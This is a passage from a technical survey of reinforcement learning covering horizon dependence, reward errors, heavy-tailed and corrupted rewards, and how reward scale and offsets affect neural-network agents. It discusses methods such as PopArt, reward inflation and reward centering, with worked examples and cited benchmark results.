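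The second assumption covers every task that satisfies the first, so guarantees are harder to prove under it. Rescaling can extend a result for rewards up to 1/H to the larger rewards, but this increases the range by a factor of H and so multiplies the required number of episodes by H².

Jiang and Agarwal (2018) conjectured that longer tasks are inherently harder, so the number of episodes an agent needs must grow in proportion to the episode length H, even when the total reward is at most 1. All the guarantees known at the time were consistent with this. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) with an algorithm for which the required number of episodes grows only logarithmically with H.

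Their algorithm starts from a finite list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for any task of the given size. It stores every transition the agent observes under the state and action that produced it. To evaluate a new policy, it combines stored transitions into an artificial episode, using each one only once, and it runs real episodes only when the stored transitions are too likely to run out. Since one real episode can help evaluate many policies, the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

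That algorithm needs exponential computing time. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gives an efficient one. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret over K episodes is at most of order √(|S||A|K) + |S|²|A|. For large K the first term dominates, and it matches the best possible regret in tasks that last a single step.

Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithm of H, but their bound contains the product |S||A| raised to a power proportional to |S|, the number of states. With ten states, two actions and an exponent of ten, that term is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

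These results count episodes, and a longer episode contains more steps. The samples in the table above can similarly be counted in horizons' worth of experience. If the horizon is ten times as long and the relative error stays fixed, an agent that estimates a model needs ten times as many samples, which is the same number of horizons' worth. Q-learning needs a hundred times as many samples, or ten times as many horizons' worth. The episode-based results also assume that the environment follows the same rules at every step. If the rules can change from step to step, Zhang and colleagues note that the regret necessarily grows by a factor of √H.

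### When the reward itself is wrong

Chen and colleagues, like Zurek and Chen, assume that the agent knows the reward function exactly, so all the error in their bounds comes from not knowing how the environment responds. In practice, the agent may learn from an inaccurate measurement or estimate of the reward.

If every reward is off by at most e, the value of any policy shifts by at most e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can shift a value by 1. The shift reaches this limit when every reward is too high by e, but that error is harmless in a task that never ends.

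Reward errors do damage when they favour one policy over another. If each reward is off by at most e, the best policy can look worse by e/(1 − γ) and an inferior one can look better by the same amount, so an agent that optimises the wrong reward perfectly can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ). Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between two activities that give rewards of 1 and 0.85 per step forever, but estimates those rewards as 0.9 and 0.95. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, but the agent picks the wrong activity and loses 1.5 out of a possible 10, compared with a maximum loss of 2 under the formula.

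Random noise in the reward is less harmful than a consistent error. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that zero-mean noise leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged. The noise makes individual updates more variable, but averaging over more episodes reduces this effect. A consistent error shifts the average update unless it affects all policies equally, and more episodes cannot remove that shift.

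Suppose a designer spends c per episode on reward labels, and the noise variance is proportional to c⁻ᵖ. A fixed budget pays for a number of episodes proportional to 1/c, so the upper bound on the extra variance in the averaged update is proportional to c¹⁻ᵖ. The designer should therefore buy the most accurate labels available if p is above 1, and the cheapest if p is below 1. Averaging the opinions of several independent annotators gives p = 1, so the bound is the same however much the designer spends per episode.

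Timor and colleagues also compared how quickly agents can learn rewards and dynamics. They studied agents that practise in a learned simulation, where one model predicts the next state (the dynamics) and another predicts the reward. Randomly generated neural networks determined both in their test environment, and the researchers trained networks of the same design to imitate them. The reward model's mean squared error fell roughly as N⁻⁰·⁹⁶, where N is the number of training samples, and the dynamics model's as N⁻⁰·¹¹. Ten times the data therefore cut the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by about 22%.

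One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while the next state consists of many. Timor and colleagues caution that the ratio depends on the size of the state and the design of the networks. The experiment also used a fixed mathematical function as its reward, so it does not show that a model of human preferences would improve as quickly.

### What the results assume

The Q-learning guarantees need suitable learning rates. A rate of η = 1/t in round t, a natural choice for averaging, works badly when the targets are themselves estimates. In the worst case, each round multiplies the initial error by 1 − η(1 − γ), and with η = 1/t the product shrinks roughly as t raised to the power −(1 − γ). Halving the initial error then takes about 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. A rate of about 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) falls more slowly and avoids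 this slow convergence.

The agent also needs data on every action in every state. It can request this data from a simulator, but an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience gets data only on what it visits. For that case, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* replaces |S||A| in the bound with 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on the state-action pair it visits least. If the agent never tries some action, the bound is infinite and the agent may miss the best policy, like the agent in the A/B task that starts with A and never tries B.

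Bounded rewards matter because a single extreme reward can distort an average. Suppose the estimate for A in the A/B task is correct at 1, and a faulty sensor then reports a reward of 1,000. With η = 0.5, the estimate jumps to 500.5, and it takes ten normal rewards to bring it back below 1.8, the value of B.

Genuine rewards, such as those in finance, can also be extreme. If their variance is finite, careful averaging largely solves the problem. *Quantile of Means* (2026) obtains, up to constants, the same regret bound as for bounded losses when losses are never negative, have finite variance and total at most H on average.

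Learning is slower when rewards have infinite variance. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) uses an average that counts samples beyond a threshold as zero. If the average of |x|ᵅ over rewards x is finite for some α between 1 and 2, the error of this estimate shrinks as n to the power −(α − 1)/α, where n is the number of samples. At α = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times the data, instead of four times with finite variance. The error is still proportional to the reward scale, so tenfold rewards need a thousand times the data for the same absolute error. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a matching slowdown in regret, which over T steps typically grows as T to the power 1/α in the worst case, instead of as √T with finite variance. Over a million steps at α = 1.5, regret is of order 10,000 instead of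 1,000.

Maity and Mitra (2025) study Q-learning with rewards that can be extreme but have finite variance, and with an adversary who replaces a fraction of them with arbitrary numbers, in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. Their agent estimates each mean reward after trimming the most extreme samples, and rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, its error shrinks as 1/√T, as in ordinary Q-learning, down to a floor proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction. Cutting that fraction from 4% to 1% halves the floor. Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid a floor of this size.

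Finally, the bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless when that number is infinite or very large. A robot arm with seven joints, each recorded at 100 positions, has 10¹⁴ states, and it will never visit most of them. The learning agent has to estimate the values of unvisited states from similar ones, usually with a neural network. Updating the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others, and the guarantees for tables no longer apply.

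## Reward scale in agents built on neural networks

If an agent stores its value estimates in a table, a designer can multiply the rewards and the initial entries by the same constant without changing the agent's behaviour. This is harder with a neural network, because it computes every estimate from shared weights that start as small random numbers regardless of the size of the rewards, and several training settings are also fixed. An agent may therefore master a game when the reward for winning is 1 but learn nothing when it is 1,000.

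### How the reward scale reaches the weights

A value network usually learns by reducing the squared gap between its output f and a target y, which is the reward plus the discounted next value. For the loss ½(f − y)², one step of gradient descent changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η (f − y) ∇f

The learning rate is η, and ∇f measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. Before training, the output is close to 0 and the target for A in the A/B task is 1, so the first error is about 1. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 raises the first error to about 1,000 and makes the first step 1,000 times as long. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) warn that large steps can move a deep network's weights to values that produce high errors.

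Later in training, scaling up the rewards can increase the gradients of the lower layers by an even larger factor. For example, consider a network with one weight in each of two layers and an output of f = w × v, where w is the output weight and v is the lower weight. If w is 2, v is 1 and the target is 1.5, the error is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 × v = 0.5 for w and 0.5 × w = 1 for v. If the rewards are ten times larger and w has grown to 20 to match, the target is 15 and the error is 5, so the gradient is 5 × 1 = 5 for w and 5 × 20 = 100 for v.

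Van Hasselt and colleagues derive the same pattern for deep networks, where doubling the targets doubles the updates to the output layer and quadruples those to the layers below. They see no good reason for the lower layers to depend on the scale, because the output weights already account for it.

Long steps can also disable individual units. A tanh unit outputs a value between −1 and 1, and its curve is almost flat for inputs far from 0. At an input of 3 its slope is about 0.01, so little of the gradient reaches the weights below it. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If its input becomes negative for all the data, its gradient is 0 and it stops learning, unless changes in the layers below revive it. Researchers call such a unit dead or dormant.

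Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, also depends on the reward scale. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, gradients of length 5 and 500 lead to steps of the same length, so an agent with large rewards stops taking bigger steps for bigger errors.

Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In the two-weight network, the smallest penalty for an output of p is λp, which occurs when both weights are √p. The network's output therefore settles at its target minus λ, or at 0 if the target is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, the network learns a value of 1.8 as 1.7. If the designer divides the rewards by ten, it learns 0.18 as 0.08, and if by a hundred, it learns 0.018 as 0.

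### Why a smaller learning rate does not cancel larger rewards

Larger rewards produce longer steps, but a smaller learning rate doesn't cancel their effect, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain in *ANS*. The learning rate multiplies the whole update, while the reward scale changes the target but not the network's current output. Suppose the network initially outputs 0.5 for an action worth 1, so the first step raises the output. If the designer divides the rewards by ten, the target becomes 0.1 and the first step lowers the output. Dividing the learning rate by ten instead would make the first step shorter, but it would still raise the output.

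When rewards are multiplied by c, a designer using plain gradient descent on the squared error can cancel the change exactly by multiplying the network's output by c and dividing the learning rate by c². The initial output then scales with the targets, as the initial entries did in the table. The error and the gradient of the output are each multiplied by c, so dividing the learning rate by c² leaves the parameter updates unchanged.

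Many agents use the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Wu and colleagues note that this removes the effect of reward scale on a policy network's updates, because there the scale only multiplies the gradient. A value network must still learn larger outputs when rewards are larger. If only the constant term in its last layer could change, by 0.001 per step, the network would need 1,000 steps to raise its output from 0 to 1 and a million to raise it from 0 to 1,000.

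On simulated walking tasks, Wu and colleagues multiplied the rewards by a constant for the value network alone, then divided its estimates by that constant before the policy network used them. Dead ReLUs became more common with higher learning rates and less common with higher reward scales. Their explanation is that smaller targets require smaller positive outputs, so training lowers the units' constant terms and brings the units closer to outputting zero for every input. On one task, an agent with halved rewards never reached a good policy. They suggest that multiplying rewards by 5 or 10 usually does no harm, but that much larger factors can prevent convergence.

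### Reward clipping and PopArt

DQN, the 2015 program that learned to play a wide range of Atari games with the same settings, clipped all rewards and temporal-difference errors to the range from −1 to 1. This let it use a single learning rate for games with very different scores.

However, clipping changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but a DQN agent receives a reward of 1 for either, so it learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. In the A/B task, clipping would cut the delayed reward from 2 to 1, so B would be worth 0.9 and A would become the better action. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider clipping a good heuristic for Atari that does not carry over to other domains.

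Their alternative, PopArt, leaves the rewards alone and normalises the targets of the value network. The network produces a normalised output g, and the agent's value estimate is σg + μ, where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. For each new target Y, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the mean, μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY, and the mean square, ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY², and sets σ² = ν − μ². The setting β determines how quickly old targets lose influence.
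2. It rescales the output layer so that σg + μ stays the same for every input. The weights become σ/σ′ times their old values, and the constant term b becomes (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, where the dashes mark the new statistics.
3. It trains g towards the normalised target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, and the next target is 100. The mean becomes 10 and the standard deviation about 30, so the network trains on a normalised target of 90/30 = 3 instead of 100. Without the second step, an estimate of 2 in another state would jump to 30 × 2 + 10 = 70. The second step changes that state's normalised output from 2 to (2 − 10)/30, which keeps the estimate at 2.

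Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the normalised target always stays within ±√((1 − β)/β), whatever the rewards. The limit is 3 for β = 0.1 and about 100 for β = 0.0001. It holds even for the first huge reward an agent receives, because the algorithm updates the statistics before it trains the network. However, β is an extra setting to choose, and a large value gives a tight limit but makes the statistics jump with every unusual target. With PopArt, the researchers could drop clipping on the Atari games without lowering overall performance.

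### Rescaled rewards in simulated robots

Researchers who trained simulated robots often multiplied the rewards by a constant. For DDPG, a method that trains a value network and uses it to improve a policy with continuous actions, earlier papers had reported that a factor of 0.1 worked best. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) found no benefit from rescaling on two tasks, Hopper and Half-Cheetah. On Half-Cheetah, unscaled rewards gave much higher returns than rewards multiplied by 0.1.

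An overlapping group, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that rescaling rewards could have large effects that were inconsistent across tasks. On Half-Cheetah, agents failed to learn at scales below 0.01, while scales of 1 and 10 often worked well. Layer normalisation, which standardises the activity within each layer of a network, changed the effect of the reward scale. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the sensitivity comes from deep networks and gradient-based training.

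Both papers provide evidence against a universal reward scale factor of 0.1, but each averaged only five runs per setting, which is too few to support much finer conclusions. Both groups also split ten runs with identical settings into two sets of five, and on Half-Cheetah the average learning curves of the two sets differed significantly. A modest difference between two reward scales could therefore come from the random seeds alone.

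### Dividing by a running estimate

An agent can also estimate a suitable divisor from its own experience. The simplest method divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the rewards, usually without subtracting the mean, because subtracting it would shift every reward by a constant. Language-model training often normalises rewards within a group of answers instead.

Return-based scaling divides by the spread of the discounted returns, which is closer than the spread of single rewards to the size of the values the network has to learn. Suppose two tasks have rewards of 1 or −1. In the first, a separate coin toss decides each reward, and the return at γ = 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 7. In the second, a single toss decides all the rewards in a very long episode, and the standard deviation of the return is about 100. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in both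 tasks, so dividing by it leaves the returns in the second task spread about fourteen times as widely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns gives them the same spread in both tasks.

With either method, the reward for the same event drifts as the statistics change. If an agent discovers a rich source of reward and the divisor rises from 1 to 10, a value estimate of 5 should become 0.5, but the network still outputs 5 until it relearns its estimates. PopArt avoids this by rescaling the output layer. If an agent learns from stored experience and saved the rewards after dividing them, its old and new rewards will also be in different units.

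In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on eight simulated robot tasks with soft actor-critic agents. Neither did better overall than leaving the rewards unchanged. On HalfCheetah, dividing by the spread of returns lowered the average score from about 15,200 to 11,900.

Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, replace the running statistics with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter treats each return G as a noisy measurement of a mean x that drifts slowly. The designer sets the variance Q of the drift and the variance R of the noise, and the filter also tracks P, its uncertainty about the mean:

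K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

x ← x + K (G − x)

P ← (1 − K)(P + Q)

The agent then learns from (G − x)/√P, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, reached the target score on the pole-balancing task CartPole after 77 episodes, compared with 306 under standard normalisation. On LunarLander they needed 750 episodes instead of 991.

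Xia and Li do not report how much these figures varied across runs. In another of their CartPole tests, the number of episodes rose from 69 to 170 when they increased Q tenfold, then fell to 98 after a further tenfold increase. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain.

The filter subtracts the average return but does not remove the reward scale, because K and P depend only on Q and R. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, P settles at about 0.095, so the agent multiplies every deviation from the mean by 3.2, however large the rewards are. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the normalised returns ten times as large unless the designer also multiplies Q and R by a hundred. A second version of the filter estimates R from recent deviations, which removes only part of the scale. When R is much larger than Q, multiplying the rewards by ten still makes the normalised returns about √10 times as large.

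### A learned update rule

An automated search discovered Disco103, an update rule in which a neural network uses the agent's recent experience to compute how the agent should change. The network has a memory that persists between updates. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested whether this memory helps agents cope with different reward scales.

The main test was Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. It receives 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Luo multiplied these rewards by seven factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and ran twelve agents at each scale. A separate experiment used three of the scales for A2C, a standard method that trains a policy and a value function together. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play:

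| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt | Disco103 | Disco103, memory held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

PopArt fixed A2C's failure at the largest reward scale but not at the smallest. Luo ruled out one explanation, that PopArt's estimate of the standard deviation had hit its lower limit, but did not identify the cause. For plain A2C, a likely cause of the failure at the smallest scale is the entropy bonus, whose coefficient of 0.01 acts as a temperature. At a scale of 0.001, catching the ball earns only 0.002 more than missing it. Even with perfect estimates, the agent would favour the right move over a wrong one by odds of e^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1. Normalising the value targets does not improve these odds if the policy still learns from rewards in their original units.

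Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at all seven reward scales, which spanned six orders of magnitude. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 reached that score over only three orders of magnitude, from 1 to 1,000, so on this task it needed the memory only when rewards were small.

The range of six orders of magnitude depends on the result at the smallest reward scale, where the score was 0.828 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.93). A second set of twelve runs at that scale scored 0.68, which would reduce the range to five orders of magnitude. On CatchLong, a longer version of the game, Disco103 reached 0.8 across three orders of magnitude with its memory and two without it.

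How much the scale matters also depends on the task. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, plain A2C kept 77% of its performance at a reward scale of 0.01 and 92% at 100. In a similar version of Freeway, at scales of 0.01 and 0.1, A2C kept less than 1% and Disco103 about 15% to 17%. A rule that works across six orders of magnitude of reward scale on Catch can therefore fail on another game when the designer divides the rewards by ten.

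### Rewards that grow during training

Lee and colleagues increase the reward scale on purpose, whereas the methods so far try to keep it steady. Their agents learn from past transitions drawn at random from a store called a replay buffer. Reward inflation multiplies each new reward by a factor before storing it, and the factor grows by a small percentage every 100,000 steps. Rewards already in the buffer stay as they are. At 2% growth, the factor reaches 1.8 after 3 million steps and 7.2 after 10 million. A variant named Fed, after the US central bank, lowers the inflation rate when gradients rise above their long-run average and raises it when they fall below.

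Lee and colleagues argue that inflation makes agents learn more from recent experience. The target for a stored transition is I × r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where I is the inflation factor, fixed when the transition is stored. If old and new transitions are alike on average, their expected updates differ only in the reward term, which is larger for the newer ones. Over a full buffer of a million transitions, 2% inflation compounds ten times, making the newest rewards 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times as large as the oldest.

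Favouring recent transitions is useful only if they differ from old ones, but the derivation assumes they don't. Inflation also gives no direct extra weight to a recent transition whose reward is 0, so the effect is weaker when most rewards are 0.

Across 30 Atari games, 2% inflation raised the average score of DQN agents from 219.5 to 244.8, and Fed raised it to 247.2. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. The agents still clipped rewards, so inflation multiplied rewards of −1, 0 and 1. In Private Eye, the average fell from 621 to 63 points, but results in that game varied enormously between runs.

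Lee and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic agents on the eight robot tasks, which use the MuJoCo physics simulator. They rescaled the results on each task so that the worst method scored 0 and the best 100, then averaged across tasks:

| Change during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6 |
| Rewards grow by 2% | 81.3 |
| Rewards grow by 10% | 46.6 |
| Rewards shrink by 2% | 36.8 |
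| Fed, with a target of 2% | 92.8 |
| Learning rate grows by 2% | 59.2 |
| Agent draws recent transitions more often | 76.8 |

This way of scoring magnifies small differences. On HalfCheetah, 2% inflation increased the return by only 2.4%. Fed increased returns by an average of 7.3% across the eight tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 13.8%. With TD3, a relative of DDPG, the gains in final scores from 2% inflation were smaller and less consistent. Lee and colleagues suggest that soft actor-critic may benefit more because the reward scale interacts with its automatic temperature.

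Sampling recent transitions more often, without changing the rewards, gave about two thirds of the gain from 2% inflation. This fits the idea that recency explains part of the benefit. Raising the learning rate at the same pace made agents worse, so inflation does more than increase the step size.

Emphasis on recent rewards can also leave an agent stuck on a smaller reward. Lee and colleagues gave tabular Q-learning agents a small prize nearby and a larger one farther away. With constant rewards, 19% of agents ended up preferring the small prize. With 5% inflation, 31% did, and with 100% inflation, all of them did. Reducing random exploration more slowly entirely prevented this preference at inflation rates up to 10%, but hardly helped at 100%.

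A second proposed explanation is that inflation keeps gradients large, which prevents units from becoming dormant. Lee and colleagues argue that a value network's gradient grows with the square of the reward scale because, when all values grow by a factor of I, both the error and ∇Q grow by I.

The second half of that claim is false for a linear learner, which computes a value as a weighted sum of fixed features. The gradient for each weight is the error times the feature. Multiplying rewards by ten multiplies the error by ten but leaves the features unchanged, so the gradient grows tenfold, not the hundredfold predicted by the square rule. A table is a special case of a linear learner, with one feature for each entry.

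In a deep network, the power depends on which layers absorb the growth. If the output layer absorbs all of it, that layer's gradient grows linearly and the lower layers' gradients grow with the square, as in the two-weight example. If a ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms spreads the growth evenly, the gradients grow with the power 2 − 1/L, which is 1.5 for two layers and about 1.67 for three. The gradient norms that Lee and colleagues measured rose under inflation, but that alone does not show that they grew with the square.

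Larger gradients need not produce longer steps either, because all the neural-network experiments used Adam, which largely cancels slow changes in gradient size. Inflation of 10% left fewer dormant units than inflation of 2% on seven of the eight robot tasks, yet performance was much worse. On HalfCheetah, a method that directly revives dormant units cut their share from 40% to 12%, compared with 38% under 2% inflation. But the method did not consistently improve performance across tasks. Lee and colleagues accept that fewer dormant units alone cannot explain the gains.

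If rewards inflate forever, convergence is not guaranteed, because the values the agent has to learn keep growing. At 2% inflation per 100,000 steps, rewards double about every 3.5 million steps and grow about 400 million times larger after 100 million steps. If the designer stops the inflation and the older transitions leave the buffer, the agent faces an ordinary task with all rewards multiplied by a constant. Tabular Q-learning then converges under its usual conditions.

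## What happens when a constant is added to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but adds the same amount to every value the agent has to learn. If the constant is 100 and γ = 0.99, that amount is 10,000, and agents built on neural networks often learn much worse policies as a result.

### The shared part of every value

Suppose a policy earns the same average reward per step, ρ (rho), in the long run wherever it starts. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split its values into two parts, following a result that David Blackwell published in 1962:

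V(s) = ρ/(1 − γ) + D(s)

The first part is the same in every state, so it does not affect which action is better. D(s), the expected discounted sum of future rewards after subtracting ρ from each, differs between states.

In one of their examples, an agent moves from state X to Y to Z and back to X, forever. It receives 3 for leaving X and 0 otherwise, so ρ = 1:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
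| Value at γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Value at γ = 0.99, with 100 added to every reward | 10,101.01 | 10,098.99 | 10,099.99 |
| D at γ = 0.99, with or without the 100 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

Now suppose the agent in X can either move on or wait one step for no reward. At γ = 0.99, moving on is worth 101.01 and waiting is worth 100.00. With 100 added to every reward, they are worth 10,101.01 and 10,100.00. The action gap is still 1.01, but it falls from 1% of the value to 0.01%. Without the offset, a 0.1% error in one of the two estimates is about 0.1, too small to change which action looks better. With the offset, the same percentage error is about 10, ten times the gap, and can make the worse action look better.

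Adding a constant to every reward can hurt even an agent that stores its value estimates in a table. If all the entries start at 0, adding 100 to every reward has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as keeping the original rewards and starting every entry at −10,000. Suppose the agent in X always takes the action with the highest entry, waits first, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the designer adds 100, the first wait raises the entry for waiting from 0 to 10, so the agent waits forever. If the designer subtracts 100 instead, that entry falls to −10 and the agent tries moving on.

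The constant term in a neural network's last layer could, in principle, represent the part of the value that all states share. Naik and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute for removing that part, because the constant term changes along with all the other weights and does not in general settle at ρ/(1 − γ).

### Adding 100 in simulated robot tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured how much adding a constant to every reward hurts performance on 15 tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. In five tasks, the robot is never reset to its starting position. In another five, the simulator resets it when it falls or flips over, and in the last five, the agent chooses when to reset. A reset reduces the reward but does not end the task. They trained DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO ten times each on every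 task, for 3 million steps per run.

Their measure compares average rewards per step at the end of training, after taking the added 100 off again:

change = (agent with offset − random policy) / (agent without offset − random policy) − 1

If a random policy earns 1 per step, the ordinary agent 5 and the agent with the offset 2, the change is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) − 1 = −75%. At −100% the agent with the offset matches the random policy, and below that it does worse.

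| Change in performance | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, simulator resets, 100 added | −137% | −126% | −85% | −63% |
| Walker2d, simulator resets, 100 added | −50% | −69% | −44% | −44% |
| Hopper, agent resets, 100 added | −58% | −41% | −11% | −15% |
| Median of all 15 tasks, 100 added | −93% | −70% | −44% | −38% |
| Median of all 15 tasks, γ raised from 0.99 to 0.999 | −14% | −9% | −9% | −13% |

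In 13 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, the agent with the offset ended up worse than a random policy. However, an offset of 100 is extreme, because SAC agents normally earned between 4 and 13 per step on the tasks where the simulator resets the robot.

Adding the constant improved performance in only one combination of algorithm and task, by 9%, when SAC controlled a four-legged robot that is never reset. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, performance fell by only 4% for DDPG and 9% for PPO. None of the four algorithms had learned either task well without the constant, so their performance had little room to fall.

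Subtracting 100 did somewhat less damage, with median losses between 30% and 47%. That fits the example of the waiting agent, in which a negative offset encourages exploration, but Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

PPO had the smallest median loss. It updates its policy using the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The part of the value that all actions share cancels out of this difference. But PPO's value network must still learn that shared part, which can slow policy learning indirectly.

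*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in a simulated network of ten machines. The agent received 1 when no machine was compromised and 0 otherwise, and the researchers shifted both rewards by a constant. Small shifts had a large effect at first, because the PPO implementation clipped the value and policy gradients together. The value gradient was 4.3 times as long as the policy gradient without a shift, and 14.4 times as long when they subtracted 1.5 from every reward. If the two gradients affect different weights and together exceed the clipping limit, this shift reduces the length of the clipped policy gradient from 23% of the limit to about 7%.

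After the researchers separated the networks and the clipping and retuned the settings, the shifts made little difference in most tests. But agents still did clearly worse at the largest shift when they had more actions to choose from and the attacker and defender moved in random order. Episodes lasted 100 steps, but the effective horizon at γ = 0.92 was 12.5 steps, so for most of an episode the task resembled one that never ends.

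### Raising the discount factor

A higher discount factor also enlarges the shared part. For an agent that earns 4 per step, about as much as in Hopper, it grows from 400 at γ = 0.99 to 4,000 at γ = 0.999. Adding 100 to every reward while keeping γ at 0.99 raises it to 10,400. The median losses in the experiments rank in the same order.

In a robot-arm task called Reacher, raising γ to 0.999 lowered performance by less than 1% for all four algorithms, but adding 100 to every reward lowered it by 187% for DDPG and 120% for SAC. Rewards in this task depend on the arm's distance from a target and are close to 0 when the arm is near it, so the shared part probably stayed small at either discount factor until the researchers added 100.

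The comparison is harder to interpret elsewhere, because γ also changes how far ahead the agent plans. In Swimmer, where a snake-like robot has to move forward, TD3 and SAC improved by about 700% at the higher discount factor. The percentage is this large because both had learned little at γ = 0.99.

### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues propose to estimate ρ and subtract it from every reward, which they call reward centering. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a running average r̄ of its rewards:

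r̄ ← r̄ + β (r − r̄)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Subtracting a running average r̄ from each reward lets the agent learn the offset once, as a single number, instead of separately for every state and action. The step size β sets how fast r̄ moves. With β = 0.01, r̄ reaches half of any constant offset within 69 steps. PopArt also subtracts a running mean, but from the value network's targets.

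The running average works less well in off-policy learning, where the agent evaluates one policy using data from another. Q-learning, for example, evaluates the greedy policy while the agent explores. The running average converges to the average reward of the policy that collected the data. If this differs by k from ρ, the average reward of the policy being evaluated, every value keeps the same unwanted offset of size k/(1 − γ).

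Naik and colleagues demonstrate this on a row of seven states with a reward of 7 at the right end and 1 at the left. The policy they evaluated moves left or right with equal chance and earns an average of 0.25 per step. The policy that collected the data moves right 70% of the time and earned an average of about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, subtracting the running average of the collected rewards therefore makes the values about 25 too low. Without centering, the shared part of the values would be 0.25/0.01 = 25, so the running average leaves an offset of about the same size in the opposite direction.

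Despite this weakness, a running average can still remove a constant that the designer adds, because the constant raises the average reward of every policy equally. A wrong average also does not change how actions rank, so the harm is slower learning.

Value-based centering updates r̄ with the temporal-difference error δ instead:

δ = r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ

r̄ ← r̄ + βδ

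If everything starts at 0 and β/η stays fixed, r̄ always equals β/η times the sum of the table, because each step adds ηδ to one entry and βδ to r̄. When the entries are high overall, r̄ is high too and pushes them down. Naik and colleagues prove that the method converges for tabular Q-learning if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably. Centering then multiplies the average entry by

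(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + κ)

where κ (kappa) is the number of entries times β/η. With 100 entries, β a tenth of η and γ = 0.99, an average entry of 10,000 shrinks to about 10.

"Reward Centering" reports a test on a queue in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. At γ = 0.99, typical learned values were 268 without centering and 0.4 with it. At γ = 0.999, they were 1,434 and 0.5. The value of 268 implies an average reward of about 2.7 per step, so correct values without centering at γ = 0.999 would be close to 2,700. The agent's values had probably reached only about half that level when training stopped. Shifting every reward up or down by 4 or 8 substantially changed learning without centering but made almost no difference with it.

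### Gains on larger tasks

When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward on their robot tasks, value-based centering prevented nearly all of the resulting loss in performance. On the ten tasks with resets, performance changed by between −8% and +5% for all four algorithms.

Centering also helped with the original rewards. These gains, from runs of 1 million steps, refer to the average reward over the whole of training, again compared with a random policy:

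| Algorithm | Value-based centering, mean gain | Value-based centering, median gain | Running average, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% | 5% |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% | 9% |
| SAC | 158% | 3% | 0% |
| PPO | 9% | 4% | 2% |

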